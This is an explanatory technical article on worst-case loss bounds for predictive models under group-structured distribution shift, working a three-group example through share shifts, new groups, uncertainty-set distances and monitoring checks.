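# Worst-Case Performance Bounds Under Group-Structured Distribution Shift

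## What a worst-case bound under group shift says

A worst-case performance bound is an upper limit on a predictive model's average loss that holds for every population in a stated collection. Such bounds are useful because people seldom use a model on exactly the population they tested it on. A hospital may buy a tumour detector that was tested on other hospitals' patients, or a police force may run face-matching software on a city whose residents differ from the test subjects. Group shift is a difference between populations that can be described through groups, such as age bands, ethnicities or hospitals. Some groups may become more common, the cases within a group may change, or a group may appear for which nobody has data. Much of the theory comes from distributionally robust optimization, a branch of operations research that looks for the decision with the best result under the worst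 probability distribution in a set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

### The average and the groups inside it

Suppose a model classifies cases from a population with three groups, A, B and C.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average error |
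|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.30 | |
| Share where the data came from | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.068 |
| Share where people will use the model | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.094 |

The first average is 0.70 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.068. It doesn't show that the model gets 30% of cases wrong in group C, because that group is so small that it adds only 0.015 to the average. Group A adds more, 0.028, with an error rate of only 0.04. If C grows from 5% to 15% of the population and A shrinks from 70% to 60%, the average rises to 0.094, more than a third higher, even though the error rate within each group stays the same.

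A *loss* measures how badly the model does on a single case, and the *expected loss* is its average over a population. The error rate is the expected loss when the loss is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A *group* is a part of the population whose members share an attribute, a label, a source such as a hospital, or some combination of these, and its *group share* is the fraction of the population in it. The *source population* is the one the available data came from, and the *target population* is the one on which people will use the model.

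Write $P$ for the distribution of cases in the source, $P_k$ for the distribution of cases inside group $k$, $p_k$ for that group's share and $R_k$ for its expected loss. The source is a mixture of its groups, and its expected loss is the same mixture of the group losses:

$$P=\sum_k p_k P_k,\qquad R(P)=\sum_k p_k R_k .$$

The target is another mixture, $Q=\sum_k q_k Q_k$, with its own shares $q_k$ and possibly its own group distributions $Q_k$.

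The rarest group in the example is also the worst, which is common. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProME* that training usually minimises the average loss, in which a rare group has little weight. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) measured the effect on TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Their simulated training data had two groups with 45% of the cases each and two with 5% each, while the test data had all four in equal shares. Accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was about 31% in the worst group.

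### Three kinds of change

A *share shift* changes only the group shares, so $q_k \neq p_k$ for some groups and $Q_k = P_k$ for all of them. The change from 0.068 to 0.094 comes from a share shift. The group losses stay fixed, so together with the new shares they determine the new average exactly.

In a *within-group shift*, the cases inside a group change. Suppose the shares in the example stay the same but the error rate in group C rises from 0.30 to 0.50, because its members are now older or the camera is worse. The average error rate then rises to 0.078, and the group losses measured on the source are no longer enough to determine it.

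A *new group* has share zero in the source and a positive share in the target. If a new group D makes up 10% of the target and A, B and C shrink in proportion, the average error rate becomes 0.0612 plus a tenth of D's error rate. The average therefore lies between 0.061 and 0.161, and the source data alone cannot narrow that range.

Real targets tend to mix these kinds of shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, uses the mixture notation above and distinguishes changed proportions from unseen groups. One of its tasks, classifying land use in satellite images, has both. The test images come from later years than the training images, and the regions vary in difficulty. The paper's model correctly classified 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa.

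According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, hospitals differ in disease prevalence and referral patterns, which affect each group's share of the data, and in scanners, laboratory assays and record systems, which alter the data within a group. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* examined six studies and found lower performance at outside sites in all of them. In one, specificity (the fraction of patients without the condition whom the model correctly clears) fell from 94% to 70% on a trauma cohort of older patients.

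Whether a change counts as a share shift, a within-group shift or a new group depends on the list of groups. A cohort of older patients is largely a share shift if the groups are age bands, but a new group if they are hospitals. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives a related example from a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's errors vary far more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. An analyst who listed groups by race only would therefore classify a change in patients' ages as a within-group shift.

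Demographic groups can differ by much more than A, B and C do. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the face-recognition algorithm that police use to search their national database. Quinn, a reporter for the news site Digit, gives the false-match rates as 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. At those rates, a set of searches that is 90% white, 5% Asian and 5% Black would have an average false-match rate of about 0.5%, and one that is 50% white, 25% Asian and 25% Black would have about 2.4%. These figures apply to one configuration. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* notes that the analysts saw the gap at a lower accuracy setting, and that the Home Office has since procured a different algorithm. The same mechanism has appeared in shops. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition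 Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that US regulators barred a company for five years from using the technology in its stores, citing higher false-positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

### The worst case, and how good a bound on it is

The target's shares and group distributions are usually unknown in advance. A worst-case analysis replaces them with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$, the set of target distributions over which the bound is meant to hold; Kuhn and colleagues, like much of the literature, call it an ambiguity set. The analyst has to choose it. The worst-case loss is then the largest expected loss over the set, which Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, write as

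$$R(\mathcal{U})=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}] .$$

The model stays fixed here. Training methods such as group DRO, which fits a model to minimise its worst-group loss, use the same maximisation but also search over models.

For the running example, let $\mathcal{U}$ contain every population reachable by moving at most 0.10 of the total share between A, B and C, with no change inside the groups. Moving a unit of share from one group to another changes the average error rate by the difference between the two groups' error rates. A and C have the largest difference, 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. The worst population in $\mathcal{U}$ is therefore the one reached by moving 0.10 from A to C, and its error rate is 0.068 + 0.10 × 0.26 = 0.094.

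Three words describe a proposed bound on this quantity.

- A bound is *valid* if the loss exceeds it nowhere in the set. Here 0.12 is valid and 0.08 is not. When the group losses are estimates from a sample, validity holds only with a stated probability.
- It is *sharp* if it equals the largest loss in the set, so that nobody can lower it without shrinking the set. Here that number is 0.094.
- It is *vacuous* if it is no lower than the largest value the loss can take. An error rate of at most 1 is true of every model on every population.

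Kim and colleagues prove the general inequality behind the calculation. Under a pure share shift, the expected loss changes by at most the amount of share moved times the gap between the worst and best group losses. This bound is always valid but not always sharp. If up to 0.80 of the share can move, the inequality gives 0.068 + 0.80 × 0.26 = 0.276. But group A holds only 0.70 of the share, so the last 0.10 has to come from B, where each unit moved adds 0.20 to the expected loss. The true worst case is therefore 0.270.

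A bound is sharp relative to a particular uncertainty set, so a sharp bound can still be useless. If the set allows a new group of any size and any error rate, the sharp bound on overall error is 1. Lowering it requires a smaller set, and that restriction must be justified.

### Bounds and predictions

A prediction of the target error rate should be close to the true value, whether above or below it, while an upper bound can be further off but must not be below the true value. For the target with shares 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, whose error rate is 0.094, an estimate of 0.085 is a better prediction than 0.12, but only 0.12 is a valid bound. The value 0.094 is also not a forecast for every population in the example's uncertainty set, which includes one where group A has entirely replaced group C and the error rate is 0.055.

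The distinction matters most when the classifier performs badly. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, examined methods that predict a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled target cases. The predictions were good on average over many shifts but often too high for individual shifts, and the gap widened as the true error grew. Rosenfeld and Garg's upper bound on the error held in effectively all of their tests, including some where accuracy dropped by as much as 70%.

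Both predictions and bounds rest on assumptions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating target accuracy is impossible without some assumption about the shift. The same labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs fit one error rate if the relation of labels to inputs stayed fixed, and another if the appearance of each class stayed fixed. A worst-case bound makes much of this assumption explicit in its uncertainty set, where others can inspect and dispute it. Some published inequalities also contain a term that nobody can compute without target labels. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, say that one such term leaves the inequality with only a qualitative relation to the target error.

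### Four ways to measure the size of a shift

An uncertainty set often consists of all distributions within a fixed distance of the source, called the set's *radius*. The table gives the formulas of four common distances for group shares, and their values for two changes to the running example. In the first, the shares become (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). In the second, a new group D makes up 0.10 of the population, and the other groups' shares shrink in proportion.

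| Distance | Formula | Move to (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | Group D arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_k \lvert q_k-p_k\rvert$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chi-squared | $\sum_k (q_k-p_k)^2/p_k$ | 0.214 | infinite |
| Hellinger | $\sqrt{1-\sum_k\sqrt{p_kq_k}}$ | 0.124 | 0.227 |
| Wasserstein | $\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,d(i,j)$ | 0.10 × d(A, C) | depends on where D lies |

Total variation is the share of the population that has to move to turn one population into the other. It is also the largest possible difference between an event's probabilities under the two populations. Chi-squared distance squares each group's change in share and divides it by the group's source share, so growth in a rare group counts heavily. Group C contributes 0.200 of the 0.214, while group A, which also changed by 0.10, contributes 0.014. Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the shares and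 always lies between 0 and 1. For the shift in the table, the square roots of $p_kq_k$ sum to 0.9847, so the squared distance is 0.0153 and the distance is about 0.124.

Unlike the others, Wasserstein distance uses a measure $d$ of how different two cases or groups are. Suppose we rearrange one population into the other by moving a share $\pi_{ij}$ from each $i$ to each $j$. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible sum of $\pi_{ij}$ times $d(i,j)$ over all such rearrangements. If A and C are similar, the move in the table is small.

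If each case belongs to exactly one group and the distribution within each group stays the same, the first three distances give the same value for the group shares as for the whole populations. The ratio of target to source density is then $q_k/p_k$ throughout group $k$.

A radius is hard to interpret without the formula for the distance it uses. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, warn that conventions differ between authors. Their Hellinger distance omits a factor of one half under the square root, which would change 0.124 to 0.175. Some authors double the total variation distance. Others swap the arguments of chi-squared, and putting the target shares in the denominator gives 0.083 instead of 0.214 for the same shift.

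The last column of the table concerns which changes a set can contain. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) prefer Wasserstein distance for changes inside groups. They argue that sets based on divergences, which include the other three distances, can only reweight cases already in the sample. Of these three, this is strictly true only of chi-squared, which becomes infinite as soon as an unseen case has positive probability. Total variation and Hellinger distance stay finite. Limiting total variation sets to reweighting is an extra restriction, which Kuhn and colleagues say most of the literature imposes.

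A bound that ignores a shift can fail even when the shift is small in chi-squared distance. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) estimates how the quarter of the population worst affected by a policy fares. Lower values are worse, so a safe estimate must be at or below the true value. The target population was at chi-squared distance 0.080 from the training population. The estimate that ignored the shift was −0.091, while the true value was −0.206, and larger samples did not fix the problem. Enlarging the uncertainty set lowered the estimate, which made it safer but weakened the bound.

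The worst-case error rate at a given radius can also depend heavily on whether the set allows changes other than shifts in group shares. In the example, replacing a tenth of the source population, all correctly classified, with misclassified cases gives a population within total variation 0.10 of the source and an error rate of 0.168. If only the group shares can shift, the worst case at that radius is 0.094. Jo and colleagues set one radius for changes in group shares and another for changes within each group, and *TPO* (2026) does the same for the human preference data that developers use to train language models.

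## Deciding which shifts the bound must cover

The worst-case error rate of 0.094 in the running example depends on four decisions: to divide the population into groups A, B and C, to assume the distribution within each group stays fixed, to rule out new groups, and to let at most 0.10 of the share move between groups. Analysts must make such decisions before computing a bound. They often have only labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, and such data cannot settle the decisions because they are consistent with many different target error rates.

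### Why unlabelled target data are not enough

Suppose a classifier predicts that a patient is ill whenever a scan shows a shadow. In the source data, 40% of patients are ill, and all of them have a shadow. Another 10% are healthy but have a shadow, and the remaining 50% are healthy without one, so the error rate is 0.10. At a new hospital, 75% of scans show a shadow. Nobody has the diagnoses yet, and at least two explanations fit the increase.

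- Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. One shadow in five still belongs to a healthy patient, so the error rate is 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15.
- Under *label shift*, the classes change in frequency while the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. This is a share shift with the classes as groups. One healthy patient in six still has a shadow, so 70% of the new patients must be ill for 75% of scans to show one. The error rate is 0.30 × 1/6 = 0.05.

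The error rate has either risen or fallen by half, and more unlabelled scans would only make the 75% estimate more precise. If the analyst allows any relation between scans and diagnoses, the error rate can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so the sharp bound is vacuous.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proves the general result for two classes, 0 and 1. Let $r(x)$ and $r'(x)$ be two candidates for the probability of label 1 given input $x$ in the target, both consistent with everything the analyst has observed. Consider a classifier that predicts 0 where $r(x)>r'(x)$ and 1 where $r(x)<r'(x)$. Its error rate under $r$ exceeds its error rate under $r'$ by the average of $\lvert r(x)-r'(x)\rvert$ over the target inputs. So if the assumptions leave more than one candidate, the data do not determine the error rate of at least one classifier.

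Covariate shift and label shift can give the same error rate for particular classifiers. In the paper's example, the inputs of each class come from a bell curve. If the source classes are equally common and the classifier's cutoff lies halfway between the curves, both assumptions give the source error rate. The paper's claim that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier in this example is therefore slightly too strong, but its general proof doesn't depend on the example.

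Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, reach a similar conclusion for models that return a set of plausible labels. A rule that uses no target labels and stays reliable under both candidate targets must return needlessly large sets under one of them. They point out that assuming covariate shift, label shift or a cap on how much more common any case can become would avoid the problem, since each assumption rules out some possible targets.

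An upper bound requires less knowledge than a prediction. An analyst who believes that one of the two explanations for the shadows is right, but doesn't know which, can still report 0.15 as a valid bound.

### Choosing the groups and what stays fixed

The groups should be based on variables that are recorded in the source data and may differ in frequency where the model is used. Finer groups make it more plausible that the distribution within each group stays the same, but they leave fewer cases per group. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a drawback of this kind for models that sort users' requests by intent and answer only when they are confident enough. Each reporting group needed its own certificate of the answers' precision, based on a labelled sample. When the researchers forbade merging groups across the dataset's 18 named scenarios, the fraction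 of requests that the models could answer under a certificate fell by 0.17 to 0.25. They still advise keeping the boundaries between groups that matter for legal or fairness reasons.

For deciding what stays fixed, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, offer a useful scheme. The analyst sorts the variables into immutable ones $Z$, mutable ones $W$ and the rest $V$, and writes the source distribution as

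$$P(V,W,Z)=P(V\mid W,Z)\,P(W\mid Z)\,P(Z).$$

Only the middle factor may change. Suppose doctors at another hospital might order a blood test more or less often for the same kinds of patient. Then $W$ is the test order, and $Z$ holds the patient's age and history. When the researchers let all the inputs of a real diagnostic model shift together, the worst case had a very different age distribution, so it was of little use for judging changes in test ordering. Holding the distribution of $Z$ fixed removed that effect. A pure share shift is the special case in which $W$ is the group and $Z$ is empty.

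Choosing $Z$ requires some causal knowledge. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which the analyst lets test ordering depend on disease alone and holds the distribution of age given disease and test order fixed. Changing the ordering rate then changes the distribution of patients' ages, which no real change in ordering policy would do.

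It is convenient to assume that the distribution of the outcome given the inputs stays fixed, but this is often wrong. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in this distribution were the most common kind. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) and, for healthcare, *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) both describe mixed shifts, in which several kinds of change occur together, as the usual case. An analyst who assumes a pure share shift should therefore be able to give a reason, such as that the same laboratory will process the samples and the same definition of the disease will apply.

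The source must also contain cases from every group in the target. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department, so reweighting emergency department data cannot account for them. If the source lacks a target group, the analyst can collect labels from that group, or cap its share of the target and assume that the model gets every case in it wrong. The second option produced the upper figure of 0.161 for a new group D with a tenth of the population.

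### How large a change to allow

Published formulas for the radius may not help with the trade-off between a safe bound and a useful one. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, note that most existing guarantees need the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. Such a radius guards against overfitting to a small sample, but a real difference between two hospitals doesn't shrink as the first one records more patients.

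**Past changes.** If group C's share has never moved by more than 0.02 in a year, a bound meant to last three years might allow a change of 0.06, which gives a worst case of 0.068 + 0.06 × 0.26 ≈ 0.084. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) sets its radius in a similar way, using the estimated probability that each feature will shift, which can come from historical data or expert judgement. Past changes are a better guide to the same hospital next year than to a different hospital.

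When there is no history, variation within the present data can substitute for it. *Robust Validation* (2020) considers regions of the validation data that contain at least a chosen fraction of the cases, searches for those where the model does worst, and makes the radius large enough to protect them. The reasoning is that future data could differ from today's average as much as parts of today's data already do. Searching every region is infeasible when there are many variables, so the method samples directions to search in or picks one by regression.

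**Census figures.** If a model will serve everyone in a town and the census puts group C at 15% of residents and group A at 60%, the analyst hardly needs a radius, because the error rate is 0.094 if only the group shares change. But patients, loan applicants and people the police search for are not random samples of residents. For them, the analyst can centre the uncertainty set on the census shares but still has to choose a margin.

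**The smallest group to protect.** *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) converts a minimum group share into a chi-squared radius, so that the bound covers every group at least that large, including groups nobody has listed. A population drawn entirely from a group with source share $p$ is at chi-squared distance $1/p-1$ from the source. Protecting every group with at least a tenth of the population takes a radius of 9, but protecting group C, whose share is 5%, takes 19. That is nearly ninety times the 0.214 needed to cover a shift that raises C's share to 15% and lowers A's to 60%. The rule is easy to explain, but it requires the bound to cover a target made up entirely of the worst group.

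Subbaswamy and colleagues ask for a proportion instead and report the average loss on the worst subpopulation of that size. A proportion of one third means that no kind of case can become more than three times as common, which is just enough for C to grow from 5% to 15%. Thams and colleagues object that a plausible proportion is often hard to guess. In their laboratory example, the worst 20% subpopulation, chosen separately among healthy and sick patients, contains only healthy patients who get the test and sick patients who don't. They prefer to limit how much the log-odds of testing can change. With a limit of 1, for example, a testing rate of 50% can move only between 27% and 73%.

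**The size at which the loss becomes unacceptable.** Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the question round. The analyst names a tolerable loss $y$, and the method finds the smallest shift that reaches it:

$$I_y=\inf_Q\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P):\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}]\ge y\}.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for group shares is $\sum_k q_k\log(q_k/p_k)$. The worst shift multiplies each share by $e^{\lambda R_k}$ and rescales, with $\lambda$ just large enough to reach $y$. In the running example, with a tolerable error rate of 0.10, $\lambda$ is about 5.5, the shares become 0.556, 0.277 and 0.167, and the divergence is 0.102. A manager can more easily judge whether group C could plausibly make up a sixth of the users than whether 0.102 is a reasonable radius.

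The answer still depends on what the shift leaves fixed. If the shift may also make misclassified cases more common inside each group, a divergence of only 0.007 raises the error rate to 0.10. Estimation also gets harder as the threshold $y$ rises. Namkoong and colleagues prove that, for losses with long tails, the error of the best possible estimate shrinks more slowly with sample size once $y$ is high enough. An analyst can report a critical subpopulation size instead of a critical divergence.

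### The same classifier under two kinds of shift

Priye and colleagues' experiments show how much depends on the form of the shift. Their classifiers answer a request only when a confidence score passes a threshold. *Precision* is the fraction of answers that are right, and *coverage* is the fraction of requests that get an answer. The thresholds come from labelled data and should guarantee a precision of 0.90. Some requests are out of scope, so they match none of the classifier's intents.

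In one set of trials, the researchers changed only the share of out-of-scope requests. When it reached 30%, the old thresholds gave a precision of 0.753, far below the target. In another set, they kept the inputs the same but turned some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors, which changed the outcome given the input.

| Shift | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
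| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the exact shares | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated ratios | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| Outcomes changed, 5% severity | New labels from the target | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| Outcomes changed, 10% severity | New labels from the target | no certificate | 0 |

Reweighting gives each labelled source case more or less weight so that the mix matches the target data. With the exact shares, it restored the guarantee but left more than half of the requests unanswered. With ratios estimated by a second classifier, it answered more requests but missed the required 0.90, even though the assumption of a share shift was correct.

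Reweighting by inputs cannot correct for the changed outcomes. The input distribution has not changed, so every case keeps a weight of 1 and the thresholds stay the same. New labels helped at 5% severity, although coverage fell by roughly half. At 10%, no trial could certify any threshold.

### Checks before and after labels arrive

Unlabelled target data can refute some choices. The analyst can see whether the observed group shares lie outside the set and whether cases from a new group appear. If the inputs within a group are distributed differently from that group's source inputs, the shift is not a pure share shift. Label shift can also be checked, because it requires the target inputs to be a mixture of the source classes. In the scan example, the share of shadows must then lie between 1/6, if every patient is healthy, and 1, if every patient is ill. A share of 0.10 would rule out label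 shift, while the observed 0.75 is compatible with it but does not establish it.

Estimating the new class shares from a classifier's outputs requires more than label shift. According to *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), the source must also contain every target class, and the classifier's average outputs for the classes must be distinguishable.

No such check can detect a change in outcomes when the distribution of the inputs stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic computed from the inputs then has the same distribution as before. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) demonstrates this with models pretrained to predict from tables. Scrambling the labels of a test batch cut accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points on nine of ten datasets, yet on those nine the shift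 detector's score stayed within 0.03 of its value without shift. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which treats covariate shift together with selection bias in the labels, accordingly lists covariate shift among the assumptions that observable data cannot directly test.

Labelled source data can supply some of the missing evidence if they come from several places or years. If group C's error rate is 0.20 at one source hospital and 0.45 at another, holding it fixed at 0.30 for a third is hard to defend. The analyst can also compute the bound from all but one of the hospitals and see whether it holds for the omitted one. The analyst should also check whether the worst-case population is plausible. If it is absurd, like the one in which only healthy patients get tested, the set is too loose, and a tighter restriction would lower the bound with no real loss of safety.

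Even a few target labels make changed outcomes detectable. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of true labels with many machine-generated ones to compute a lower bound on the model's current loss. The monitor raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original loss by more than a chosen tolerance, and its false-alarm guarantee holds without any assumption about the shift. Small changes can still take a long time to detect. Priye and colleagues' monitor, which labelled 5% of the traffic, caught only 11.3% of outcome changes at 2.5% severity within 2,000 probes.

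## Computing the bound when only the group shares change

If the distribution of cases within each group stays the same, the group losses $R_k$ are constants, and the target's expected loss is $\sum_k q_k R_k$. The bound is the largest value of this sum over all shares $q_k$ in the uncertainty set. The calculations here assume that the analyst knows the group losses exactly.

### Any mixture of the groups

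Suppose the target can be any mixture of the listed groups. Shares are never negative and sum to 1, so

$$\sum_k q_k R_k\ \le\ \sum_k q_k \max_j R_j\ =\ \max_j R_j .$$

An average over groups cannot exceed its largest term, so the worst group's value is an upper bound. The bound is sharp because a population drawn entirely from that group reaches it. In the running example, the bound is 0.30. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) states the same result in terms of linear programming. A linear function of the shares has its maximum at a corner of the set of possible shares, and each corner is a population with only one group.

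This bound doesn't use the source shares, so it holds even if the analyst has them badly wrong, but it is often far above the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with four groups defined by the type of bird and the background. It classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. The bound on its error rate over all mixtures of the groups is therefore 0.40, about fifteen times the average error of 0.027.

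The argument needs a measure of performance that averages over cases. Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, apply the argument to principal component analysis, which summarises data in a few dimensions. For centred data, the variance a summary captures in a mixture is the average of the variance it captures in each source. They prove that the summary with the best worst-case performance across sources also has the best worst-case performance across mixtures.

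Precision, the fraction of positive predictions that are correct, causes no difficulty even though it is a ratio, because the precision in a mixture is still a weighted average of the group precisions. The weights depend on how many positive predictions each group receives.

The bound can fail for measures that compare cases from different groups. Suppose a model gives ill patients a risk score of 0.7 and healthy patients 0.6 at one hospital, and 0.2 and 0.1 at another. Within each hospital, it ranks every ill patient above every healthy one. But the second hospital's ill patients score below the first hospital's healthy ones. If the hospitals contribute equally and half the patients at each are ill, the model ranks only 75% of ill–healthy pairs correctly in the pooled population, which is worse than its result at either hospital.

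### Caps on the shares

A target that consists entirely of group C may be implausible. A few outlier groups can also determine the worst-group loss on their own, as described in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022). To prevent this, the paper restricts the shares so that no small set of groups can take all the weight.

One such restriction caps each group's share of the target at $1/k$. The worst case is then the average of the $k$ largest group losses. With $k=2$, the worst target in the running example is half B and half C, and the bound is 0.20. Another restriction fixes the list of shares but not which group has each one. If the target's shares are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 in an unknown order, the worst case has the largest share in C and the smallest in A, for an error rate of 0.237.

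Neither rule takes account of how common each group is now. A cap relative to the source shares does. If no group can become more than three times as common, C can reach at most 0.15 and B at most 0.75, which leaves 0.10 for A. The bound is

$$0.15\times0.30+0.75\times0.10+0.10\times0.04=0.124 .$$

This number is a conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of the population with the largest losses. Here $\alpha$ is one third, and each case is assigned its group's average loss. The cap limits C's growth but lets B's share triple from 0.25 to 0.75, which an analyst may find no more believable than a target made up of C alone.

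### A limit on the distance from the source

A distance limits the changes in all the shares jointly.

**Total variation.** With radius $r$, the inequality that Kim and colleagues prove gives the bound

$$R(P)+r\,(\max_k R_k-\min_k R_k).$$

For $r=0.10$ it is again 0.094. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives this formula with a radius twice the one used here and assumes that this doubled radius is smaller than the smallest share. The example violates that assumption, since the doubled radius is 0.20 and C's share is 0.05. The formula is still exact because it only requires the lowest-loss group's share to be at least as large as the share that moves, and A's share is 0.70.

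Beyond radius 0.70, where A is empty, the bound rises more slowly. It reaches 0.30 at radius 0.95, where everyone belongs to C. Kuhn and colleagues solve the more general problem in which share can move to any outcome, including single misclassified cases. That freedom produced the higher figure of 0.168 for the same radius of 0.10.

**Chi-squared.** The increase in loss is $\sum_k (q_k-p_k)(R_k-R(P))$. Subtracting $R(P)$ changes nothing, because the changes in share sum to zero. Dividing one factor by $\sqrt{p_k}$ and multiplying the other by it gives

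$$\sum_k \frac{q_k-p_k}{\sqrt{p_k}}\cdot\sqrt{p_k}\,(R_k-R(P))\ \le\ \sqrt{r}\ \sigma,\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_k p_k\,(R_k-R(P))^2 .$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz: a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Here the first root is at most $\sqrt r$, by the definition of the chi-squared radius. So the bound is the mean loss plus the square root of the product of the radius and the variance of the group losses. In the example, the variance is 0.0035, and a radius of 0.214 gives a bound of 0.068 + 0.027, or about 0.095.

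The shares that reach this value are

$$q_k=p_k\left(1+\sqrt r\,\frac{R_k-R(P)}{\sigma}\right).$$

The formula is exact as long as none of the resulting group shares is negative. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) therefore limits it to small radii. In the example, A's share reaches zero at a radius of about 4.46. Beyond that radius, the formula still gives a valid upper bound but is no longer exact. At radius 9 it gives 0.245, while the true worst case is 0.239. At radius 19 it gives 0.326, although no mixture of these groups can have an error rate above 0.30.

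**Kullback–Leibler and Hellinger.** For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst shares are again proportional to $p_k e^{\lambda R_k}$, and Hu and colleagues find the constant by binary search. With Hellinger distance, the shares must satisfy $\sum_k\sqrt{p_kq_k}\ge 1-r^2$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$q_k\ \propto\ \frac{p_k}{(\mu-R_k)^2},$$

where $\mu$ is larger than every group loss and a one-dimensional search again finds it. The allowed shares form a convex set and the loss is linear in them, so the solution is the true maximum. For radius 0.124, $\mu$ is about 0.598 and the bound about 0.094.

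The Wasserstein bound depends on the distances between groups. Suppose A, B and C are successive age bands, with neighbours at distance 1 and A and C at distance 2. Moving share from A to C raises the error rate by 0.26 per unit of share, but only 0.13 per unit of distance. Moving it from B to C raises the error rate by 0.20 per unit of distance, so in the worst-case target, all the extra share of C comes from B.

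The table compares the five. Each radius is the distance from the source to the target with shares 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

| Distance | Radius | Worst shares of A, B, C | Bound | Radius at which the bound reaches 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.600, 0.250, 0.150 | 0.094 | 0.95 |
| Chi-squared | 0.214 | 0.547, 0.313, 0.141 | 0.095 | 19 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.072 | 0.578, 0.276, 0.145 | 0.094 | 3.00 |
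| Hellinger | 0.124 | 0.589, 0.264, 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.88 |
| Wasserstein | 0.20 | 0.700, 0.050, 0.250 | 0.108 | 1.65 |

All five sets contain that target, so no bound can be below 0.094. The first four bounds are nearly equal, so the choice among those distances matters little here once the analyst has fixed a plausible target to cover, but the radius matters much more.

An analyst can add limits on the shares to any of these sets. For example, if C can't exceed 0.10 of the target, a total variation radius of 0.10 allows 0.05 to move from A to C and another 0.05 from A to B. This cap lowers the bound from 0.094 to 0.084.

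### What the groups add

Hu and colleagues show why it is worth fixing the distribution inside the groups. With 0-1 loss and a divergence set that may reweight single cases freely, the worst-case error rate is an increasing function of the average error rate, rising until it reaches 1. Ranking models by worst-case error therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average error, and adds no information about which is more robust.

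When individual cases can be reweighted within chi-squared radius 0.214, the bound is about 0.185 both for the model in the running example and for a second model whose error rate is 0.068 in every group. When only the group shares can change, the bound is 0.095 for the first model and 0.068 for the second, because changing the shares can't raise the overall error rate if every group has the same error rate.

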